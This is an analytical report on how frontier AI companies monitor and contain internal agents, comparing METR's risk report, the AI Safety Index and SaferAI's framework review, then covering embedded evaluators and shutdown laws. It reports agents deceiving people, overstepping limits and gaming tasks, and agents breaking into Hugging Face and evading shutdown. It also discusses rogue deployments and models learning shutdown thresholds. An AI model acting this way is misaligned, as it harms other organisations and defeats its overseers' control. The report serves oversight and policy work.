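METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came out on 19 May 2026, the day Guidelight launched. It covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not xAI. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chain of thought. The companies also supplied private information, including how their staff used AI and how they monitored it. METR wrote a private report for each company, got that company's approval to publish any confidential details, and then wrote the public report.

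The main question was whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. This would be a bigger problem than the firewall incident, where the agent was at least working on something an engineer had asked for.

METR sorted its evidence into means (the harmful things an agent is able to do), motive (whether it might try them) and opportunity (whether it would succeed despite the company's safeguards). Guidelight's six practices all concern opportunity. METR's report also shows how much harmful behavior the safeguards have to stop, which Guidelight's scores can't show.

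METR judged the agents' means using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as the work took little effort to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. As for motive, agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. It also found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality.

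METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it robust. The agents couldn't hide a large one if the company actively investigated, or keep one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

The reassuring half of this conclusion depends heavily on the agents being poor at hiding. A company that is safe for that reason will become less safe as its agents improve, unless its controls improve too. METR expected robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, which makes Guidelight's low scores for containment more worrying.

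Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI took nine days to trace the break-in to them. The incident fits the first half of METR's conclusion but is weaker evidence about the second half, because the agents had no particular reason to survive a shutdown.

METR was unusually frank about the weaknesses of its exercise. Any company could withdraw without explanation before it had approved the use of its private information, and METR would not have told the public. Outsiders therefore can't rule out that a fifth company took part and withdrew because it disliked the findings. Companies could also remove or anonymise private details, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the missing details highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment.

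METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Its report can support Guidelight's finding that there are gaps, but it provides almost no evidence on whether Guidelight ranked the companies correctly. The phrase "varied in quality" could describe four mediocre monitoring systems, or two good ones and two that hardly work.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranks companies. Its seven reviewers included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and David Krueger, a founding research director of the UK's AI Security Institute. They graded nine companies in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the results.

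Anthropic came first in the Index with 2.66 out of 4.3, a C+. OpenAI followed with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, both a C. Meta got 1.32, a D+, and xAI got 0.65, an F. Guidelight tied Anthropic with OpenAI. The Index ranked eight of the other nine pairs of companies in the same order as Guidelight, but it put Meta above xAI, while Guidelight put xAI above Meta.

The two scorecards also disagree about how far Google is behind. In the Index, Google trails OpenAI by 0.27 points, or about 6% of the scale. Guidelight put it a full point behind on a 5-point scale, or 20%. Google benefits from the Index's wider scope, which covers work that wouldn't earn it a point for gating an agent's high-risk actions. It matched Anthropic and OpenAI with a C+ for risk assessment, and the reviewers praised its watermarks, which help people identify AI-generated content.

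Existential safety is the domain most like Guidelight's assessment. It covers a company's strategy for preventing an AI catastrophe, its technical safety research, its support for outside research, and its internal monitoring and control. The Future of Life Institute reported that no company scored above a C− in this domain, but the grades in its table are lower. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google got a D, and the other six companies failed.

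In that domain, the Index's ranking closely matches Guidelight's, with Anthropic and OpenAI level at the top, Google behind them, and Meta and xAI at the bottom. Only one of the domain's four indicators deals directly with monitoring and control, so some of the match could be luck. Still, a separate panel reached much the same result, which should reassure readers who worry that Guidelight's founders were unfair to Google or xAI.

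The reviewers' comments are also consistent with Guidelight's findings. Their warning that "detection is not prevention" is close to Guidelight's finding that the companies were better at monitoring agents than at stopping them. They advised Anthropic to take prevention as seriously as detection. They said OpenAI should assess the risks of using a model internally before its staff use it widely. They couldn't tell which internal body at Google could halt a deployment independently of the executives, which a containment plan should specify.

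The Index has a different weakness from METR's report. As eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* points out, its grades are averaged expert opinions, not the results of an audit. The institute also keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that all seven reviewers thought a company was mediocre or that some gave it a B and others a D. Because the evidence stopped in early June, the reviewers graded the companies before the public knew about any of the summer's break-ins.

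### Why Meta and xAI change places

Meta rose from sixth place in the previous Index to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Yet Meta failed Guidelight's assessment and xAI narrowly passed. The Index's grades for each domain explain most of the conflict:

| Domain | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ | D− |
| Current harms | D− | F |
| Safety frameworks | C− | D |
| Existential safety | F | F |
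| Governance and accountability | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | D+ | D |

Meta leads in every domain except existential safety, the one closest to Guidelight's subject. Its biggest lead, 1.3 grade points, is in governance, which covers a company's structure and its protection of whistleblowers, neither of which Guidelight scored. Because the two reviews measure different things, their rankings could both be right even though they differ.

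The Future of Life Institute credited Meta with a more detailed account of how it identifies risks, and with paying outsiders who report flaws related to catastrophic risks. Its reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure linking a breach of xAI's own danger thresholds to its decisions about releasing a model. These are good reasons to prefer Meta overall, but they provide very little information about who checks an agent's work overnight.

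The institute's survey may have contributed too. For the December 2025 edition, xAI answered the survey and Meta didn't, according to Axios' *AI firms flunk existential risk planning, new report finds* (2025). That edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), noted that xAI had shared more about how it assessed risk. By the summer of 2026, Meta was answering the survey, and Axios listed xAI among the companies that didn't respond.

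Answering the survey gives the reviewers extra information and also counts directly towards a company's grade, as one of the ten indicators for information sharing. The direct credit can't explain much of the change in rank, because Meta leads in information sharing by only a third of a grade. But the survey asked far more questions about whistleblowing than about anything else, and whistleblowing falls under governance, where Meta's lead is biggest. Some of the change in rank may therefore be due to which company answered the survey. That can't be the whole explanation, because the reviewers also criticised Meta for suppressing dissent, in particular by enforcing an agreement that forbids criticism of the company.

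xAI's F in the Index was a close call, as Meta's was in Guidelight's assessment. If the Index starts a D− at 0.7, xAI missed one by 0.05. The distance between the two companies is a better guide than the letters. Meta leads by 0.67 points in the Index, while xAI leads by only 0.17 in Guidelight's study. The Index is decent evidence that Meta is the more careful company in general. Neither review shows a convincing difference in how well the two control their internal agents.

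### What the companies promise on paper

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025, uses the narrowest evidence of the three reviews. Researchers at SaferAI graded only what twelve companies had written in their safety frameworks. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

These percentages look much worse than Guidelight's, where the two leaders got half marks, but the standards are different. SaferAI held the companies to the standards of industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. Its researchers say low scores may be natural for a field this young. They also argue that AI companies may not be able to learn from accidents the same way, because some could be irreversible.

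SaferAI's finding on loss of control is the closest to Guidelight's. It judged the companies' measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped" because their frameworks typically described research the companies hoped to do instead of safeguards they would use. Guidelight seems to have found the same problem at Google, whose roadmap for controlling AI earned it little credit for implementation.

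Many frameworks were also vaguely worded. They said a company "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, often without making clear who would have the final say. A containment plan written this way would be nearly useless in an emergency at night, because the person on duty would know that a shutdown was possible, but not whether the rules called for one or whose permission to get.

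Several companies also measured their risks against their competitors'. Each can then relax its standards a little whenever the others do, so the whole industry can become less careful without any company looking unusually reckless.

Few people at the companies were in a position to object. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, although Anthropic scored 75%.

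SaferAI calculated that a company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%, three times the median. By the same calculation, a company in Guidelight's study that combined Anthropic's five 3s with OpenAI's 3 for containment would get 18 points out of 30, or 60%. So companies could improve a lot by imitating each other, but they would still be far from full marks on either standard.

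*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* measures only promises, and it mostly shows whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. Its scores are also a year old, and companies have revised their frameworks since, not always for the better. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached a danger line.

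Anthropic came first or tied for first in all three rankings. This is some evidence that it is the most careful of the companies, but all three rankings also reward a company for publishing a lot, as Anthropic does.

### How independent are the reviews?

Guidelight used METR's report for part of its evidence, so the two reviews are not fully independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company's monitoring is weak, and that a reviewer reports a weakness 80% of the time when it is real and 30% of the time when it isn't. One such report raises the probability to 73%. Two independent reports raise it to 88%, but if the second reviewer relied entirely on the first, it stays at 73%. Guidelight's review falls between these two cases, because it also used many other documents.

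The overlap is also uneven, because METR could provide evidence about four of Guidelight's five companies but not about xAI. If this affected the ranking, it should have helped Meta, which still finished a point below xAI. The effect was probably small, since METR avoided singling out companies.

The other two reviews, the Index and SaferAI's evaluation, overlap in a different way, because both judge safety frameworks under the same four headings: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Different people did the grading, but they evidently had similar ideas of a good framework. If those shared ideas leave out something important, both reviews will miss it.

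All of the reviews also depend to some extent on what companies say about themselves. If a company exaggerates in a public document, Guidelight and the Index's reviewers may both believe it, and their agreement would not be further evidence. METR was in a better position to catch such an exaggeration, but it needs the companies' cooperation to get access. A reader commented below METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

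METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for this work, though companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. The four companies in the *Frontier Risk Report* had no right to block its publication. Anthropic did have a veto over a review that METR published in October, although it removed nothing, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also relies on companies' goodwill and has no legal power to make them share their models.

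Some critics worry more about who the evaluators are. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that several have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long taken AI risk seriously. People from the same circles may well share assumptions about which risks matter, which could explain why several reviews cover loss of control. It doesn't explain their findings well, though, because an evaluator's beliefs about AI don't affect whether a company has published a containment plan.

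Nobody has a settled way to measure these risks, which is a deeper reason for caution. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, makes this point in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify cleanly, and that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other scientists could then draw their own conclusions and tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one.

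The reviewers who saw the least produced the reviews that are easiest to check. Anyone can look up Guidelight's evidence, and the Future of Life Institute documents its own in two long appendices. METR saw far more, but readers have to take much of it on trust. The reviews are more useful together than any one of them alone, because METR's access partly makes up for the shallowness of the public evidence, which readers can check for themselves.

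### Has METR repeated its assessment?

METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but on 5 December its home page showed no second *Frontier Risk Report*. METR did publish an assessment in November, but it covered only Anthropic and was about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, so it isn't the planned repeat.

METR's evidence about internal agents is therefore almost nine months old, and its finding about monitoring may be the most out of date. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported, based on the UK AI Security Institute's tests, that models are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than the institute had expected.

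## How did the companies respond to the study?

Within three months of the study, Anthropic and OpenAI had each agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. They were also planning an industry standards body with Google. These steps relate to practices that Guidelight graded, but the companies gave other reasons for letting the evaluators in. Both cited an agreement with the White House, and Anthropic also cited a promise it had made in September.

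It is unclear whether any score changed after Guidelight invited the companies to correct errors or disclose more.

### What kind of reply could change a score?

Guidelight scored only public evidence, so a company could change its score by pointing to a document Guidelight had missed, but not by saying it had a secret safeguard. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) made a general case for secrecy, though not about the company's scores. It says Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. This does little to excuse Anthropic's 0 for containment, because revealing who may order a shutdown would hardly help an attacker.

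A promise to improve shouldn't raise a score until the company keeps it. Scott writes in *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?* that OpenAI earned its 3 for containment mostly by pausing workloads and describing its steps. Other companies could earn points the same way, ideally without waiting for a break-in.

### METR moves into Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, a workspace in Anthropic's offices and the use of internal tools. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic did have a veto over the review that METR published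 the same month.

Anthropic can still require narrow redactions. These do little harm if METR can tell readers that something is missing and whether it affected the conclusions, but they would matter much more if Anthropic could remove a finding without readers knowing.

The arrangement is most relevant to third-party review, for which Guidelight had already given Anthropic a 3. Full marks there would add only two points, raising Anthropic's average from 2.50 to 2.83. Anthropic could gain the same two points by publishing a containment plan good enough for a "limited" score.

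METR's staff can't replace such a plan, because they have no authority to shut a model down, but they may be able to find out whether Anthropic has a plan. If METR reported that it had read the plan and seen Anthropic's staff practise it, readers would learn more than they can from Guidelight's score of 0.

Anthropic likens the evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Both have daily access, but bank examiners also have legal power, so a bank can't remove them for asking questions it dislikes. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, which the company can withdraw.

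Anthropic also wants evaluators to be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company they evaluate. That rule would bar Guidelight's co-founder Steven Adler from evaluating OpenAI, because he still owns part of it. The rule is sensible for evaluators with access to private records, but it matters less for a study based on public ones.

Anthropic is working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, which have less access and more limited publication rights than METR. SecureBio specialises in biological threats, so its work probably has little to do with whether Anthropic can stop a coding agent from opening a firewall. Accenture is a large consulting company, and its independence would be harder to defend if it also earned money by helping clients use Claude.

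Anthropic is also in early discussions with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July. Hugging Face could end up helping to check Anthropic's agents. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reports. Repeatability is the hardest of these for an embedded evaluator, because if METR bases a finding on internal records, other researchers can't repeat the work without the same access.

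### OpenAI's four evaluators

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also have embedded evaluators with employee-level access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes this as a response to Anthropic's pledge. Competition seems to have pushed OpenAI to promise more scrutiny, although discussions of AI safety usually treat it as a reason for companies to cut corners.

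The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four evaluators, each with an agreed scope: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised.

Apollo's agreement comes closest to the practices Guidelight graded. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own alignment or controls, or those of their successors. The staff will examine whether training encourages this, tests can bring it out, it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and a model's reasoning would reveal it.

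The question about reasoning is relevant to monitor efficacy because the answer would help show how far OpenAI can trust monitors that read a model's reasoning. The question about internal use is relevant to containment because, if Apollo finds a model undermining its controls, OpenAI will have to decide what to do while outsiders are on site.

Transluce has a shorter and narrower job. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work on how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task as intended). This won't directly show whether OpenAI monitors its internal agents well. But OpenAI relied partly on its own tests when it argued that Astra behaved better than its predecessor, so an outside opinion on such tests would help readers decide how much to believe the results.

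The evaluators can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Security researchers often accept a delay so that a company can fix a flaw before attackers read about it. A delay does more harm when the finding concerns a model the company is about to release. OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing that it had rated the model Critical, so a report delayed by even a week would have come out after the model.

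Apollo did secure the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". This fixes a weakness of METR's exercise in the spring, when a company could have withdrawn without the public knowing. If OpenAI withholds important records from Apollo, readers should at least be able to learn that it did.

OpenAI also lists safeguards and monitoring systems among the subjects for its evaluators. It had not let the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in examine its safeguards.

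### Does the difference in access matter?

An employee who notices something odd can ask a colleague, search the records and look into another team's work. An evaluator with a fixed scope may have to renegotiate the agreement before doing the same, or may never see the odd thing.

After a security alert on 27 June, for example, OpenAI let its hacking test continue. An evaluator assigned to review alignment tests might have had no reason to know about the alert, and perhaps no permission to read it. An evaluator with an employee's access could have come across it and asked why the test was still running.

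Time limits cause a similar problem. Ten weeks passed between the agents' first notes to each other in May and OpenAI's discovery that they had attacked Hugging Face. A six-week pilot couldn't have covered the whole episode, but Apollo's four months could have if they had started at the right time.

Starting with a limited scope is defensible. OpenAI is admitting four organisations at once, and each extra person with broad access raises the risk that secrets will leak. A team with one clear question may also get further with it than one free to look at everything. Anthropic gives employee-like access only to METR. The two companies therefore differ less than it first appears, but OpenAI's chief executive had promised more than the company delivered.

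Mowshowitz reached a similar view. He welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that OpenAI had let them in voluntarily. He thought the pilot plausibly met OpenAI's commitment to the White House but clearly did not meet Altman's pledge, which the company seemed to be retreating from. He hoped the pilot would lead to fuller access.

Even complete access lets an evaluator learn only what the company itself can find out. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. That would be valuable, but Anthropic took about three months to discover that its own models had broken into other organisations. Six METR employees working in its office that spring might also have missed it, unless they had thought to search the old test records.

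### Standards written by the companies

Google's most visible step was to join a plan for common standards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported on 15 September that the three companies were exploring a self-regulatory organisation. They were basing it on the US body that oversees brokers and investment firms.

That description fits the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation, but it can fine or expel its members, and American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join. An AI body without a similar requirement would be much weaker, because a company that disliked a rule could leave.

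Meta might never join the standards body. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). This doesn't necessarily have anything to do with Meta's F, since a company can support strong controls and still not want three competitors to write its rules. But Meta's objection would be more convincing if it published better controls of its own.

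xAI wasn't among the three companies in the reported talks either. That is weak evidence about xAI's intentions, since the three may not have invited it.

A standards body could eventually address all six of Guidelight's practices, including containment plans, where outside evaluators can help least. But Google still only plans to take part in the talks, and it received little credit for plans the first time. The body could also compete with Guidelight. If it set a lower standard, a company could pass the industry's test, fail Guidelight's, and advertise only the test it passed.

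On 4 December, the White House said that American AI developers had committed to establishing minimum oversight standards by 31 January 2027 and to hiring an outside auditor to verify that their models are safe, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it was relaying a White House announcement.

In eight weeks, the companies can write down what they already do, but they probably can't build much that is new. If they have to agree on a minimum, the least prepared company will have a strong reason to argue for a low one. The auditor could still substantially improve third-party review, especially at companies that have had little of it. That will depend largely on whether the auditor can examine how a company uses its models internally, because checking only finished products would miss most of what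 Guidelight was asking about.

### What staff have said since

Current and former employees have been franker about the gap between what the models can do and how well anyone controls them. Jakub Pachocki admitted that OpenAI could rely less on reading its models' reasoning, and when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Neither is a neutral witness, since Pachocki has reasons to protect his employer and Coxon, who resigned in protest, has reasons to make the problem sound serious. But Pachocki's admission went against his company's interest, which makes it more convincing than a reassuring statement from him would have been. Coxon's accusation is harder to weigh because it concerns the companies' motives and priorities as well as the state of their safeguards.

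Evaluators inside the companies could make better use of what employees know. An evaluator who talked informally with the OpenAI team that noticed the agents' unauthorised activity in May might have learned more than one who read all the company's policy documents. OpenAI's protocol for the new assessments includes rules for discussions with employees. How freely staff can talk under those rules may matter as much as which files the evaluators can open.

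## Why do companies publish so little, and what does the law require?

Containment plans got the lowest scores of the six practices in Guidelight's study, even with OpenAI's score of 3 included. A company that publishes nothing about containment may fear being held to a specific promise, worry about helping attackers or rivals, or have no plan to publish. The remedy depends on the reason, because requiring companies to publish their plans would do little good if they have none, and requiring them to write plans would be unnecessary if they already have good ones.

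### Legal risk

A lawyer quoted by TechCrunch gave a legal reason for publishing so little, which is that regulators can treat a specific safety promise as deceptive marketing if the company later breaks it. In the United States, this is mainly the job of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), the FTC counts a statement, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. The FTC was writing about hidden political bias in AI models, but the same test applies to safety promises.

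The FTC has already acted against exaggerated claims about AI. The National Law Review gives the example of DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer" for $49.99 a month. A case about a broken containment promise would be harder to win, because the FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to customers, most of whom have never thought about a company's internal agents.

Legal risk helps explain why containment scored lower than logging. When a company describes its logs, its lawyers can check the description against current practice before publishing it. A containment plan is a promise about how the company will respond to a future incident, and lawyers cannot be sure that managers will keep it.

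A company that publishes specific commitments can be accused of breaking them. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating California's AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI disputed this, and the state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, according to Fortune (2026). The group could make the accusation only because OpenAI had published commitments specific enough to check against its conduct, so a cautious lawyer at another company might conclude that vaguer wording is safer.

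But legal risk explains companies' vague promises better than it explains their silence about what they have already done. A company that rehearsed a shutdown in June can say so without promising anything about the future.

### Attackers and rivals

Publishing a detailed containment plan could help an attacker, including the model itself. Models learn from text on the internet, so a model could learn what would trigger its shutdown and stay just below that threshold. This is a good reason to keep thresholds and technical steps secret, but not to hide the plan's existence. OpenAI has described some of its steps, and there is no public sign that this helped an attacker.

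Worry about rivals is an even weaker reason not to publish. A shutdown plan might reveal how many copies of a model a company runs, but it wouldn't help a competitor build a better one. Some of the companies also seem willing to agree on common rules. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces the talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a standards body to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. A company that saw its safety procedures as a competitive advantage would have less reason to join such talks. A company might still not want to be the first to publish a plan, since it would face the legal risk and the criticism alone.

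### No plan to publish

Guidelight's co-founder Steven Adler has warned that a company without a plan would be improvising against a faster adversary. The agents that attacked Hugging Face averaged nearly five actions a minute. If managers had spent half an hour working out who was allowed to order a shutdown, the agents could have taken about 150 more actions.

Two reviews suggest that companies' plans are missing or unfinished. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute concluded that no company had demonstrated a credible plan for preventing loss of control. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and that they often used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. A containment plan needs a trigger, so a company that hasn't decided how much risk is too much probably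 hasn't finished its plan. But both reviews rely heavily on what companies disclose, so it's hard to tell from them whether a plan is missing or secret.

In April and June 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran exercises simulating a fast-moving loss of control at a leading AI company. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that existing monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do. Companies may have improved in the year since. But OpenAI, the company that scored 3 for containment, found a copy of the model behind the Hugging Face attack nine days after it began shutting that model down.

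Companies probably publish so little mainly because their plans are unfinished. A company may have some emergency procedures but no agreement on who makes the final decision, and its lawyers would see no reason to publish a draft. A company whose main concern was secrecy could still confirm that it had a plan and withhold the details. Anthropic's score of 0 suggests that it hadn't done even that by Guidelight's cut-off date.

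### What the law requires

California and the European Union have laws that address some of the same issues as Guidelight's study, and the US House of Representatives has a bill on shutting AI systems down.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | In force since January 2026 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | In committee in late November 2026 |
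| **Practices it touches** | Containment and third-party review | Third-party review directly, the others as possible safeguards | Containment and circuit-breaking |
| **Act or disclose?** | Disclose, then keep to what was disclosed | Both | Mostly act |
| **Who sees the information** | The public sees the framework, the state sees the rest | Mainly the EU's AI Office | Homeland Security, and Congress after an emergency order |
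| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |

### California's SB 53

Two years ago, California nearly required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely and to hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, SB 1047, and set up a working group to propose a different approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The law that followed relies mainly on disclosure. In *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature states that it intends to create more transparency, but that safety will also depend on developers taking due care.

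The law's fullest duties apply to developers that build the most capable models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks, responds to safety incidents and uses outside assessors. The framework must also cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. According to the National Law Review, the company must review the framework every year and update it within 30 days of a material change.

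SB 53 doesn't require a company to log its agents' activity, gate their actions or write a good containment plan. A company can comply by honestly describing a weak approach. But it has to follow the framework it publishes, so a company that promises more has more ways to break the law. Legislators softened this effect a little by exempting reasonable, good-faith statements from the ban on misleading ones.

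Every three months, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The California Legislature exempted these summaries from the state's public records law. State officials may therefore know things about Anthropic's internal agents that Guidelight couldn't find out, although Anthropic writes its own summaries.

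Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Under the law, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to defeat its controls can count even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it.

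The state attorney general enforces SB 53, and private citizens can't sue under it, according to The National Law Review. For a company just large enough to face the law's full requirements, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of its annual revenue, so bad publicity would probably hurt more than the penalty.

Congress may limit what states can require. As introduced, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Rubio-Licht says OpenAI supports the bill. One of its sponsors released a summary on 19 November under which the bill would instead keep state laws that offer more protection than the federal law, but no bill text had followed by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

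### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires companies to reduce risks as well as describe them. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce their systemic risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

The details are in a code of practice published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but a company that follows it can more easily show that it is obeying the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance in some other way.

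Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to examine loss of control as one of four standard risks. They send the AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission, a safety framework and a report on each model. They must also use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. Under the code, monitors and gates are possible ways to reduce risk rather than fixed requirements, so a company could comply without adopting all six of Guidelight's practices.

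The public sees much less than the AI Office does. The code asks companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets. The code requires faster reporting than SB 53, giving a company five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including one in which the model copies itself out of the company's systems.

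The Act is weakest on internal deployment. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. One of its recitals (explanatory notes that guide how courts read the law) suggests that a model used only for internal work isn't on the market unless it is essential to a product for others or affects people's rights. On that reading, the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack could fall outside the Act, even though companies should consider risks throughout a model's life under the code.

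A company with €10 billion in annual revenue could be fined €300 million. The Commission can also order a company to restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it, but the company could still use the model itself in California.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would direct the Department of Homeland Security to require companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. It would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

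After a serious incident, the department could order a company to slow or shut down a system. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. The company would also have to preserve the model and its records, and the department would check compliance, inspecting the company's premises if necessary. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), an incident can count as serious even if nobody is hurt. A model only has to hide its actions from a monitor or interfere with a lawful instruction to shut it down. This threshold is much lower than California's and closer to what Guidelight meant by a model trying to defeat its controls.

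The bill would still not guarantee a containment plan, because a company could have a working off switch but no agreement on who may use it. The department would have to consider requiring a graduated response, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or going back to an earlier version, but it could decide not to.

The bill might not cover the incident that preceded it either. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers systems offered to third parties, while the attack began in a test of an unreleased model. A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that a test is no longer controlled once the agents are on another company's servers. The company's lawyer would then rely on "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't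 define. Homeland Security could extend the bill to more systems by updating its definitions, but Congress could avoid this argument about testing by excluding only tests that stay within their limits.

Companies would have 15 days to report an incident to the department. The public couldn't use freedom of information laws to read non-public information that companies submitted. The department would have to explain any emergency order it issued to Congress.

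In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If that fails, someone will have to introduce it again. Lieu will then be better placed to help, because in January he becomes the fourth-ranking House Democrat and his party will control the chamber.

### Confidential review

Companies could let an independent reviewer read the real plan, test it and publish a conclusion without the sensitive details, as a compromise between full publication and silence. The evaluators now working with Anthropic and OpenAI could do this if their agreements allow it.

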